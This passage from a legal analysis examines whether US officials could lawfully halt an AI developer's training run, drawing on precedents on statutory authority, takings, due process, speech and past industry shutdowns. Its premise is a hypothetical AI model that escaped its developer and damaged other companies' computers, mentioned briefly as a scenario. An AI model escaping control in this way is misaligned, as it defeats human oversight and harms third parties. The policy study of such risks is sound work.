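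The government could then fall back on the President's own constitutional powers. Jackson thought these might be enough in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and he expected the result there to depend more on events than on legal theory. If the escaped model were shutting down hospitals at the time, a judge might well hesitate to interfere. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court accepted that a president must resist an armed attack without waiting for Congress, but that case concerned a war rather than an American company's faulty software. Jackson also rejected the idea that command of the armed forces makes the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

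A president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had provided several lawful methods and Truman had chosen a different one. The developer would argue that Congress has also refused the power to halt a domestic training run, because it ended most DPA controls over the civilian market in 1953 and limited IEEPA to foreign threats in 1977. The government would answer that nobody in Congress was thinking about AI in either year, and that Congress cannot refuse a power it never considered. The developer would have a much stronger case if the President broke a condition in the statute, for example by rationing chips nationwide without making the findings that section 101(b) of the DPA requires.

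### The major questions doctrine

Truman lost because he had no statute. Later presidents have usually had one, and the dispute has been about whether it authorised their actions. Under the major questions doctrine, the government must show clear authorisation from Congress for a power of vast economic or political significance, even if the statute's words could be read to grant it.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is the leading case. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on carbon dioxide that most coal power stations could not meet just by running more efficiently. Their owners would have had to burn less coal or pay for more gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on a clause in the Clean Air Act that let it identify the "best system of emission reduction". By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the clause did not clearly authorise the agency to move the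 country away from coal. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the word "system" could cover the plan. But he reasoned that the agency was claiming a sweeping new power under a rarely used part of an old law, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme.

The developer would say that a halt order has the same faults. Even if "allocate" can mean "forbid", a safety ban would be a new use of a 1950 law. The government would answer that section 101 is hardly obscure, since the Pentagon routinely uses the section's priorities power. That answer is weaker for the allocation power, which the government has used much less.

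The eviction case is closer to a halt order in one respect, because officials were responding to a disaster that was already killing people. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent, to keep them from moving into crowded homes and spreading COVID-19. It relied on a 1944 law allowing regulations "necessary" to stop diseases from spreading between states. Congress extended the ban once, for a month, and the CDC then extended it several more times.

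In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the CDC's eviction ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote even though he thought the ban unlawful, because it was due to end in a few weeks. The CDC issued a new ban in August, and the Court blocked it by six votes to three in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*. The majority said that the 1944 law covered measures such as fumigation and disinfection, and that Congress would have to clearly authorise a nationwide eviction ban. The pandemic had killed more than 600,000 Americans by then, so a catastrophe does not by itself relax the requirement for clear permission. Kavanaugh's first vote suggests that a firm end date may help an order survive, but officials cannot count on that argument if they renew the order.

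### The tariff case

President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

Lim (2026), in *What Makes a Question "Major"?*, notes that the main analysis in Roberts's opinion relied on IEEPA's text and structure. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Roberts pointed out that IEEPA lists nine things a president may do and that taxing is not one of them. The three justices appointed by Democratic presidents, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined this part of his opinion and thought it was enough to decide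 the case.

Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part in which Roberts applied the major questions doctrine. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected this argument in 2023, when it struck down President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. He also quoted Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that the first IEEPA emergency, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, is still in force.

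The government also wanted an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts accepted that presidents have some independent powers in that field, but the government had conceded that presidents have no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch added that the doctrine might have less force where Congress and the President share authority. Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, and wrote that in foreign affairs cases courts "read the statute as written", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

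The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. The justices might divide differently over a domestic halt order. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito all voted against the government in the power-plant, eviction and student-debt cases. If they saw the imaginary run as a domestic matter, they would have little reason to make an exception, and six justices might demand clear authorisation. If they saw it as national defence, they might side with the President, as they did on tariffs. Sotomayor and Kagan dissented in those earlier cases, reading broad health and environmental laws generously, so they might be more open to a safety order than their votes on tariffs suggest. Gorsuch criticised them for treating the cases differently.

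Law firms expect challengers to keep using the major questions doctrine. Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) advises anyone contesting a high-impact government action to consider raising it, because a majority of the Supreme Court is still willing to apply it. The justices disagree, however, about when and how it applies.

The tariff ruling also partly helps the government. Roberts contrasted tariffs with the powers that IEEPA does list, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. A halt order is a prohibition, so the President would only need to show the foreign interest and the foreign threat. Roberts also distinguished IEEPA from a 1962 trade law that lets the President take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, calling this "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Section 101 of the DPA has similar wording, so a government lawyer could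 cite the ruling in support of an allocation order.

### Who decides what "allocate" means?

From 1984 until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after the case that established it. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so agencies get less deference when they interpret the laws they administer (Yale Journal on Regulation).

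Congress can still give officials discretion. A judge decides where that discretion ends and whether officials used it reasonably. Under the DPA, a judge would decide, without deferring to the government, whether forbidding training counts as allocating chips. If the judge said yes, the President would have wide discretion over which chips to allocate and on what conditions. The judge would give some weight to Commerce's rule that a directive may tell a company to "stop or reduce production," particularly because Commerce wrote it years before this dispute, but would not be bound by it.

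The government would have more trouble with the word "release", on which the deemed-export rule depends. ECRA does not define the word, so BIS has defined it by regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation if the reading reflects the agency's considered judgment. A reading that BIS first announced in an overnight letter would be unlikely to qualify, especially if it contradicted BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies.

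The developer might struggle to get a judge to consider this. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies, and Congress exempted most export decisions from review under that law. The developer would probably have to argue that Commerce acted completely outside its powers, and the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed.

"Export" is the easiest of these words to apply. American engineers training a model in an American building export nothing. A judge could see that without an agency's help, and would reach the same conclusion even when deferring to the agency.

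### Deference to findings of emergency

Courts defer more to presidents when the dispute is about facts or risks. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review how a president used discretion that Congress had given him. A judge would probably accept a president's finding that an escaped model threatened national defence, even if independent experts thought the threat modest.

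In the tariff case, the government went further and claimed that courts could not review an emergency declaration. Roberts did not rule on this claim, but he treated it as a reason to read IEEPA narrowly, because a president who could declare an emergency without review would gain enormous power by signing a document.

Judges may also agree that an emergency exists and still reject the government's response to it. In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oilfield, where overproduction had driven down prices, and sent troops to shut the wells. The state later let the wells reopen under tight limits. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court agreed that a governor has wide discretion to decide whether an insurrection exists, but it unanimously upheld an injunction against Sterling's production limits because nothing about the unrest had made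 them necessary. The developer in the imaginary case could concede that the escape was an emergency and argue that the remedy was to secure its test computers.

Deference also depends on officials being honest about their reasons. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. If emails revealed that officials wanted to punish the developer, a judge would be much less likely to trust their account of the danger.

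### Is one training run a major question?

The developer would argue that AI is an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that whether it may build more powerful models is the kind of choice Congress makes for itself. The government would reply that it had stopped one run by one company. Two weeks on 100,000 chips costs about $67 million at the price assumed earlier, while the eviction ban affected nearly $50 billion. In the tariff case, the government itself cited projections of $4 trillion in lower deficits.

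Two rulings the Court issued on 13 January 2022 could support the government. The Court blocked a rule requiring 84 million workers to be vaccinated or regularly tested for COVID-19, but allowed a vaccine requirement for about 10 million staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funding. The second rule was closer to what the health department had always regulated. By analogy, a short-term order to a named company, tied to a specific accident and to defence work, stands a better chance than a general ban.

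The developer could reasonably answer that judges look at the power the government claims as well as how it has used that power so far. Gorsuch made this point about tariffs. The President's lawyers had acknowledged that on their reading a future president could tax petrol cars to fight climate change. If "allocate" lets a president forbid any use of chips that he considers dangerous, it might also let him withhold steel from carmakers or fuel from airlines. The government would need to show that the DPA's link to national defence sets a real limit.

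A halt order works best if it also covers similar runs, other cloud providers and rival developers who might obtain a checkpoint, but each addition makes it look more like regulation of an industry and so more likely to fall under the major questions doctrine. An order to one company, with an end date and a real defence use for the chips, would probably avoid the doctrine or satisfy it, while an open-ended ban on every run above a certain size probably would do neither. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately block compulsory licensing of AI models without a plausible statutory basis. An industry-wide halt without such a basis would be at least as vulnerable.

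### Would a kill-switch bill count against the government?

Some bills would give officials an express power to shut down AI systems, often called a kill switch. A developer could argue that such a bill would be unnecessary if older laws such as the DPA already granted that power. Judges have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. Justices Black and Frankfurter both relied on Congress's 1947 refusal to allow seizures, and Chief Justice Roberts relied in 2022 on the climate schemes that Congress had declined to pass.

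However, in a 1990 pension case the Supreme Court warned that failed bills are a dangerous guide to the meaning of an earlier law. Members may vote against a bill because they dislike its details or believe the government already has the power. A pending bill is even weaker evidence, since Congress has not decided anything. The developer would have a stronger argument if Congress debated and voted down an amendment adding a halt power to the Defense Production Act itself.

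The developer could also cite Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, which disclaimed compulsory licensing. Just Security notes that the order invoked no statute. But the President's choice not to use a power in that order doesn't show that he lacks it.

Supporters of a kill-switch bill could reduce the risk by adding a sentence saying that the bill does not limit any existing authority. If the bill passed, a halt order under it would have the clear authorisation that the doctrine requires, but the President would have to follow any conditions Congress attached. If he used the DPA to avoid them, the developer would compare him to Truman, who seized the steel mills instead of using the procedures Congress had provided.

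## What constitutional claims could a developer bring?

A developer could challenge a halt order even if Congress had clearly authorised it, because the Constitution also limits what Congress can authorise. The developer could claim that the order took its property without payment, denied it a fair hearing or restricted its speech. If a law named the developer, the developer could also claim that Congress was punishing it without a trial. These claims lead to different remedies, and compensation paid years later would not satisfy a developer that wants to resume training soon.

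### A closed gold mine and a seized coal mine

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The closest case to a halt order is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), which concerned the wartime closure of gold mines. In 1942, copper mines were short of skilled workers, and the War Production Board hoped to get them from the gold mines. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the Board's order, L-208, told gold mines to begin closing immediately, stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop almost everything else within 60. Owners could still maintain their machinery and keep the workings safe. The Board exempted small mines and heard hardship appeals. It did not occupy any mine or make the owners sell equipment. The order lasted until June 1945.

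Six mining companies later won in the Court of Claims, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million, roughly ten times that in today's money. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the government had not taken possession of anything and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful wartime regulation. Few gold miners had moved to the copper mines, but the Court still thought the Board's decision reasonable.

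Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry at severe cost. He thought the government had got everything it wanted from the mines by making them idle, so the owners were in the same position as if it had seized them.

A halt order would closely resemble L-208, since it would stop the work and leave the equipment in place. The case also supports the government's reading of the DPA. The Board relied on the wartime statute whose allocation wording Congress reused in 1950, and the Court accepted a ban on using equipment the mines already owned. But L-208 was meant to free workers and machinery for the war, while a plain ban on training might leave the chips idle. The Court also relied on the sacrifices that total war demands of everyone, so a single company stopped in peacetime could argue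 that it was carrying a burden the whole public should share.

If officials took over the data centre, the government would probably have to pay. In May 1943 it seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It made the managers its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up placards reading "United States Property!" All nine justices agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, according to the opinions on FindLaw. Pewee recovered only $2,241.26 of its $36,128.96 operating loss, because the lower court attributed only that part to government operation, mainly a wage increase, and the company had not appealed for the rest.

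An order to divert the cluster to defence work falls between the two mining cases, and the developer's claim might depend on its contract with the cloud provider. During the First World War the government requisitioned the output of a Niagara Falls power company, which then cut off water that a paper mill leased. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) the Supreme Court made the government compensate the mill's owner, because the lease was property and the government had taken it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) a steel buyer lost a cheap supply contract when the government requisitioned the manufacturer's whole output. The Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it over. A developer with a lease on identified machines could cite *International Paper*, but if it only had a contract for a certain amount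 of computing, the government would cite *Omnia*.

Sending the developer's chips to defence work would give officials a better argument under the Defense Production Act, but it would also give the developer a better claim for payment. A plain ban would probably cost the Treasury nothing, but it is the order a judge is most likely to find unauthorised.

### Temporary bans

When the government restricts property without occupying it, judges usually apply a test from the Supreme Court's *Penn Cent. Transp. Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 50-storey office block above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The owner lost, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the terminal. Judges now weigh the economic impact on the owner, what the owner reasonably expected when investing, and the character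 of the government's action. They also compare the loss with the whole property, not just the part the rule affects. Eagle argues in *The Four-Factor Penn Central Regulatory Takings Test* that this comparison works as a fourth factor because it changes the weight of the other three.

The main case on temporary bans is the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Officials had stopped virtually all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they wrote a plan to protect the water. The landowners argued that a ban on all economic use is a taking, however short. The Court disagreed, 6–3, because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. The majority accepted that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism" but refused to set a limit. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in dissent that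 the government would have had to pay if it had leased the land for the same period.

A half-trained model doesn't keep its value as well as land does. Going by the estimates Barnett collected of how fast training methods improve, a rival starting 60 days later could match the halted model with 17 to 49 percent less computing. The developer would argue that no court can restore its lead. The government could answer that the chips still have other uses, such as running the developer's released models. The Supreme Court once upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers because owners could still use them in other ways.

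The government would also argue that the halt is a safety measure. In *Tahoe-Sierra* the Court repeated an earlier suggestion that even a ban on all use may not require compensation if it is a genuine safety regulation. The hypothetical model has already damaged several companies' computers, whereas the gold mines were not hurting anyone. This defence would be weaker if the developer showed it had fixed the fault.

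Developers can argue that they did not expect a halt, since they invested billions when no law provided for one. But several of their chief executives have called for a slower pace, which would make that argument awkward for their companies. The *Penn Central* test leaves judges a lot of discretion, which is one reason it has critics. Epstein (2026), a property-rights scholar, complains in *The Curse of 'Penn Central'* that the test now threatens even routine financial transactions.

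### A rough price for 60 days

At the price assumed earlier, the developer's 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $288 million over a 60-day halt. If it can recover half of that by using the chips for other work, the loss falls to $144 million. If it also expected the new model to earn a profit of $1 billion a year, releasing it 60 days late would cost about another $164 million, and more if customers went to a rival.

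A court would probably leave out the delayed profits, because compensation for a temporary taking is normally the reasonable value of using the property. That makes $288 million a sensible upper limit on the award in this example. Whether the developer gets anything could depend on what the judge compares that sum with.

| What the judge treats as the whole property | Assumed value | Share lost in a 60-day halt |
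|---|---|---|
| A 90-day training run | $432 million | 67% |
| A three-year lease on the chips | $5.3 billion | 5.5% |
| The company | $100 billion | 0.3% |

In a takings claim, the developer would measure its loss against the training run, but this would overstate the harm, because the run could resume from its last checkpoint. A judge who followed *Tahoe-Sierra* would be more likely to measure the loss against the whole lease, and a loss of 5.5 percent rarely wins a takings case.

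### Why the money comes later

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property as long as it pays. In a footnote to a 1981 mining case, the Supreme Court wrote that a taking is unconstitutional only if just compensation is unavailable. The Tucker Act makes compensation available by letting owners sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. A judge asked to stop a taking will therefore normally refuse and tell the owner to seek compensation there.

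Takings suits are slow. Pewee waited eight years for its $2,241.26, and the gold mine owners lost their case 16 years after L-208. A takings claim could still discourage officials from ordering a long halt, since the Treasury would have to budget for possible compensation.

The developer may also be able to claim compensation for an order that a court has already struck down. Landlords sued for compensation over the pandemic eviction ban, and the government argued that the ban could not be a taking because Congress had never authorised it. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument in 2024. According to the ABA Journal, the court reasoned that an unlawful action can count as authorised if officials took it within their duties and in a good-faith effort to carry out an act of Congress. The court also held that the ban was a physical taking, relying on a 2021 ruling about union organisers entering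 farms.

The developer could use the first part of that decision to claim compensation for the days its chips stood idle before a judge lifted the halt. That claim might fail if the order had no statutory basis at all. The second part helps less, because a halt order does not force the developer to let anyone onto its property. The law may also change. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit refused to rehear the landlords' case, and a judge who agreed with the refusal wrote that the question of authorisation would linger until the Supreme Court resolved it.

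### Stopping first and hearing the company afterwards

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and some kind of hearing beforehand. Courts decide how much process is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden the extra procedure would place on the government, including any delay in protecting the public.

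An emergency can justify the government acting before it holds a hearing. The clearest example is the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn*. After a coal-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless, Congress required federal inspectors to stop work at once at any surface mine whose violation of the rules created an immediate danger to the public. The company could ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Secretary had to answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The company could also get a full administrative hearing and then go to court.

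A district judge had blocked these orders after officials overturned three that inspectors had issued against one company. The judge thought the criteria were too subjective and the five-day period too long. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure, finding that the three reversals showed the reviews worked, but it added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

Officials could write most of these safeguards into a halt order by stating the danger in specific terms, promising to answer any request for relief within five days, and letting the order expire after 30 days unless they had held a hearing. Section 101 of the DPA requires none of these steps, so a judge would look at what the officials did. The DPA's loose wording would not by itself make the order unconstitutional. In *Hodel* the Court noted that it had accepted phrases as general as "unsafe or unfit to manage" in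 a law on savings and loan associations.

Under *Mathews*, the developer would emphasise the $4.8 million a day and the risk that officials had misunderstood a technical fault. It would argue that they could at least have telephoned its engineers first. That is a fair point if the company has been open with the government, but if officials suspect that someone will copy a checkpoint out of the building, a warning would defeat the purpose of the order. The government's best argument is that the halt is easy to reverse. Deleting the weights is not, so officials would have much less excuse for ordering it before a hearing.

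The developer could also claim a right to see the evidence against it. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence.

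Ralls won better procedure but did not recover its wind farms, because the court left Obama's order in place. A developer that won a similar case might get documents and a meeting while the halt continued. Officials could avoid losing such a case by sending the unclassified evidence with the order or soon afterwards. An unexplained letter like Lutnick's to Anthropic would leave them more exposed to such a challenge.

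### Is training a kind of speech?

The First Amendment gives the developer its best hope of a quick injunction, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. But the developer must first show that a halt order restricts speech. If the order restricts only conduct, the First Amendment gives the developer almost no help. If the conduct has some expressive element, judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the order must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. If officials object to the content of the speech, judges apply strict scrutiny, and the government usually loses.

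The closest cases on computer code arose from 1990s export controls on strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a machine do something.

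Both rulings centered on the fact that programmers read source code and exchange ideas in it. Nobody reads model weights that way, and during a training run the chips mostly do arithmetic on them. The developer would do better to compare itself to an editor, because the developer's staff choose the data and decide how the model should answer. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be expressive. The developer would add that the First Amendment also applies when the government blocks the production of speech instead of censoring its content.

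The government could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) in response. New York State officials had sought to close an adult bookshop for a year because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, even though the shop sold books, because the reason for closing it had nothing to do with the books. A halt order based on the damage the escaped model caused would fit this reasoning well, but an order meant to suppress opinions the model might express would not.

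Judges have only begun to decide whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, in a case over the death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot, a Florida federal judge said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, and the parties later settled. In October 2024, a California judge blocked most of a state law on deceptive election videos after the maker of an AI-generated parody sued, but that case involved a person using AI to express his own views. A developer could make neither argument for a half-trained model with no users.

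Judges could also assume, without deciding, that the First Amendment applies to a halt order. The Supreme Court did this for the forced-sale law in *TikTok v. Garland*, its January 2025 ruling. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting data on 170 million American users was unrelated to the content of their videos, and it upheld the law. Under the same approach, a short halt order tied to a specific accident would probably survive. The developer would point out that Congress passed the TikTok law after years of study, while officials wrote the halt order overnight. It would also offer to train without an internet connection, and the government would need to explain why that was not enough.

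Harvard Law Review notes that the exemptions for published software in the export rules and for informational materials in sanctions law both reflect First Amendment values. The DPA has no such exemption, so a developer fighting an order under it would have to rely on the Constitution itself. An export letter that stopped engineers from discussing the model's design with colleagues would restrict speech more directly than an order to stop the computation, and would be easier to challenge. An order forbidding the developer to publish the weights would also be easier to challenge, because judges are most suspicious of bans imposed before publication.

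Courts are suspicious of orders that block speech in advance, but they sometimes allow them. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, reasoning that a mistaken ban would infringe the magazine's rights but a mistaken refusal could contribute to nuclear war. Officials who feared a catastrophe from a model would make the same comparison, but they would need more than a hypothetical accident to show that the danger was that serious.

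A developer that had criticised the administration could also claim that the halt was retaliation for its opinions, as Anthropic claimed against the Pentagon in 2026. That claim depends on the officials' motives and does not require a judge to decide whether training is speech.

### A law that names one company

The Constitution forbids Congress to pass a bill of attainder, which is a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Supreme Court used this rule in 1946 to strike down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees accused of subversion. A developer might argue that a law requiring it alone to stop training is also a bill of attainder.

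The Bill of Attainder Clause would not help a developer challenge a Commerce Department order, because courts generally apply it only to legislation. It could matter if the President halted a training run for ten days and asked Congress to extend the halt, since the extension would be a statute about one company.

Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, argued that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, when it banned federal agencies from using the company's products in December 2017. The appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in November 2018. It accepted that the law named Kaspersky, but asked whether the ban resembled historical punishments, whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish. The judges concluded that Congress was protecting government networks. The same court rejected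 TikTok's attainder claim in 2024.

A 60-day halt that left the developer its weights, staff and other models would probably count as protection rather than punishment, unless members of Congress had spent the debate denouncing the company. A law banning it from ever training another model would be much closer to the punishments that courts have struck down, such as barring named people from their profession. If the developer won, the court would strike the law down and the training run could resume, unless another order still applied.

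Congress could avoid most of this risk by writing the law to cover every training run above a certain size. The major questions doctrine makes a broad agency order more vulnerable, but it does not limit what Congress can do by statute.

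## When have governments shut down domestic industries abruptly?

No government is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop training a model, so the best evidence on how a halt order would work comes from other industries. Six cases in which officials wanted people to stop work are a better guide than seizures, because the officials who took over American steel mills in 1952 and the Dutch chip maker Nexperia in 2025 wanted the factories to keep running.

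### Clearing the sky in a morning

On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every civil flight in the United States. The FAA first banned take-offs nationwide after hijackers flew two planes into the World Trade Center. At 9:42 a.m. its command centre learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon, according to *8.1 FAA Awareness*, an account of the agency's communications that day. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

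More than 4,500 aircraft were flying at the time. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) says the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, gives the FAA's official time as 2:16 p.m., still less than five hours after Sliney's order. Flights began to resume gradually two days later.

Sliney did not need a new legal power. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the FAA already had a legal duty to regulate the safety and security of civil aviation, and pilots must normally follow controllers' instructions. The agency also had a 1971 plan, written with the military, for controlling civil flights in an emergency. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reports that the FAA's 17,500 controllers directed the landings. They could radio the order and watch on radar as pilots obeyed.

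No court ordered US airspace reopened after the September 11 attacks. A heliport operator in Washington that later flight restrictions had put out of business sought compensation, but a federal appeals court held in 2005 that it had no property right in the airspace. Airlines received help from Congress, which passed a law within eleven days of the attacks that gave them $5 billion in grants for losses that included those from the grounding, and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

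### The drilling moratorium

The Interior Department also had an existing power to suspend work when it halted deepwater drilling in 2010, but it lost in court within a month. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs offshore leases, provides for suspending operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. Two days later his officials issued a general notice and wrote to the operators of the 33 wells in progress.

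Hornbeck Offshore, whose ships served most of those operators, sued on 7 June. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June, a day after the hearing. Judge Martin Feldman found that Salazar had probably acted arbitrarily, because the department's safety report gave no reason to think that all 33 rigs were dangerous. Most had passed an inspection after the explosion. The report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the notice covered anything deeper than 500. Officials also did not seem to have considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules. Feldman did not decide whether the statute allowed a blanket suspension.

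Feldman was also troubled by the report's claim that outside engineers had reviewed its recommendations. Most of those engineers said publicly that they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium.

The companies gained little from the ruling. Six days later, an Interior official told an industry meeting that a second moratorium was coming, and one executive took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Salazar replaced the order with another that had the same scope but a longer explanation and more evidence. He lifted it on 12 October. The suspension had lasted four and a half months, with a 20-day gap.

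Feldman held the department in contempt and later approved about $530,000 for the companies' legal fees and costs, but an appeals court reversed both decisions by two votes to one. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Judge Southwick (2013) wrote for the majority that Feldman had faulted only the department's failure to explain itself, and that his injunction did not forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. Southwick added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that the department lacked the power to impose one.

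A developer fighting a halt order would therefore want the judge to rule that the DPA does not cover a ban on training, because Commerce could not fix that problem by explaining the order better. If the judge blocked the order only because Commerce had explained it badly, Commerce could issue a better one within weeks.

The case is otherwise fairly encouraging for the government. Feldman mainly objected that Salazar had stopped many companies because of one company's accident, but the developer in the imaginary case had the accident itself. His objection would apply if officials extended the halt to rivals whose models had not escaped.

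The government paid nothing for the suspension. BP, which had hired the Deepwater Horizon, agreed to set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs.

### Germany's older reactors

In March 2011 Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors using a legal power whose conditions it had not met. A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March, and by 15 March Chancellor Angela Merkel had announced that the reactors would shut for three months. On 16 March the federal environment ministry asked the state governments, which supervise reactors, to order the shutdown. The states relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the supervisor temporarily stop a reactor that is breaking the rules or may be dangerous. The energy company EnBW took two reactors offline on 16 and 17 March. On 18 March the state of Hesse ordered another company, RWE, to stop its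 Biblis A reactor and not to restart Biblis B, which was already offline for maintenance.

RWE sued on 1 April. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), a state parliamentary inquiry report, Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the orders unlawful on 27 February 2013 for two separate reasons. The ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing, and the facts did not satisfy section 19(3). That December, the Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand because of the lack of a proper hearing alone.

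Officials could have avoided the first mistake. The ministry's own specialists raised legal concerns while the orders were being drafted, and Biblis B was due to stay offline until late May, so officials had time to ask RWE for its views on at least that reactor. The second mistake was harder to fix, because nothing had gone wrong at Biblis. A halt order issued after the hypothetical escape would have a stronger factual basis.

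RWE won in court 20 months after the orders expired, but an August 2011 law had already permanently closed both reactors. The ruling helped it sue for about €235 million in damages. EnBW had obeyed the orders without challenging them in court, and in 2016 a court in Bonn rejected its claim for €261 million. Lang and Lang (2016) explain in *EnBW* that under German law a company generally can't accept an unlawful order and claim damages later.

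They add that a lawsuit would have suspended the order, so EnBW could have kept its reactors running. German officials can usually prevent the suspension by ordering immediate enforcement, but they must justify doing so. In the United States, a halt order would normally stay in force until a judge blocked it, which gives the government a considerable advantage in the first days.

The permanent closures cost Germany more than the temporary ones. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law but held that parts of it violated property rights. The court later explained that the law neither let the companies use up almost all of the electricity allowance each plant had received in 2002 nor adequately compensated them for what they could not use (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020). In 2021 the government agreed to pay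 four companies about €2.4 billion.

### The last civilian cars

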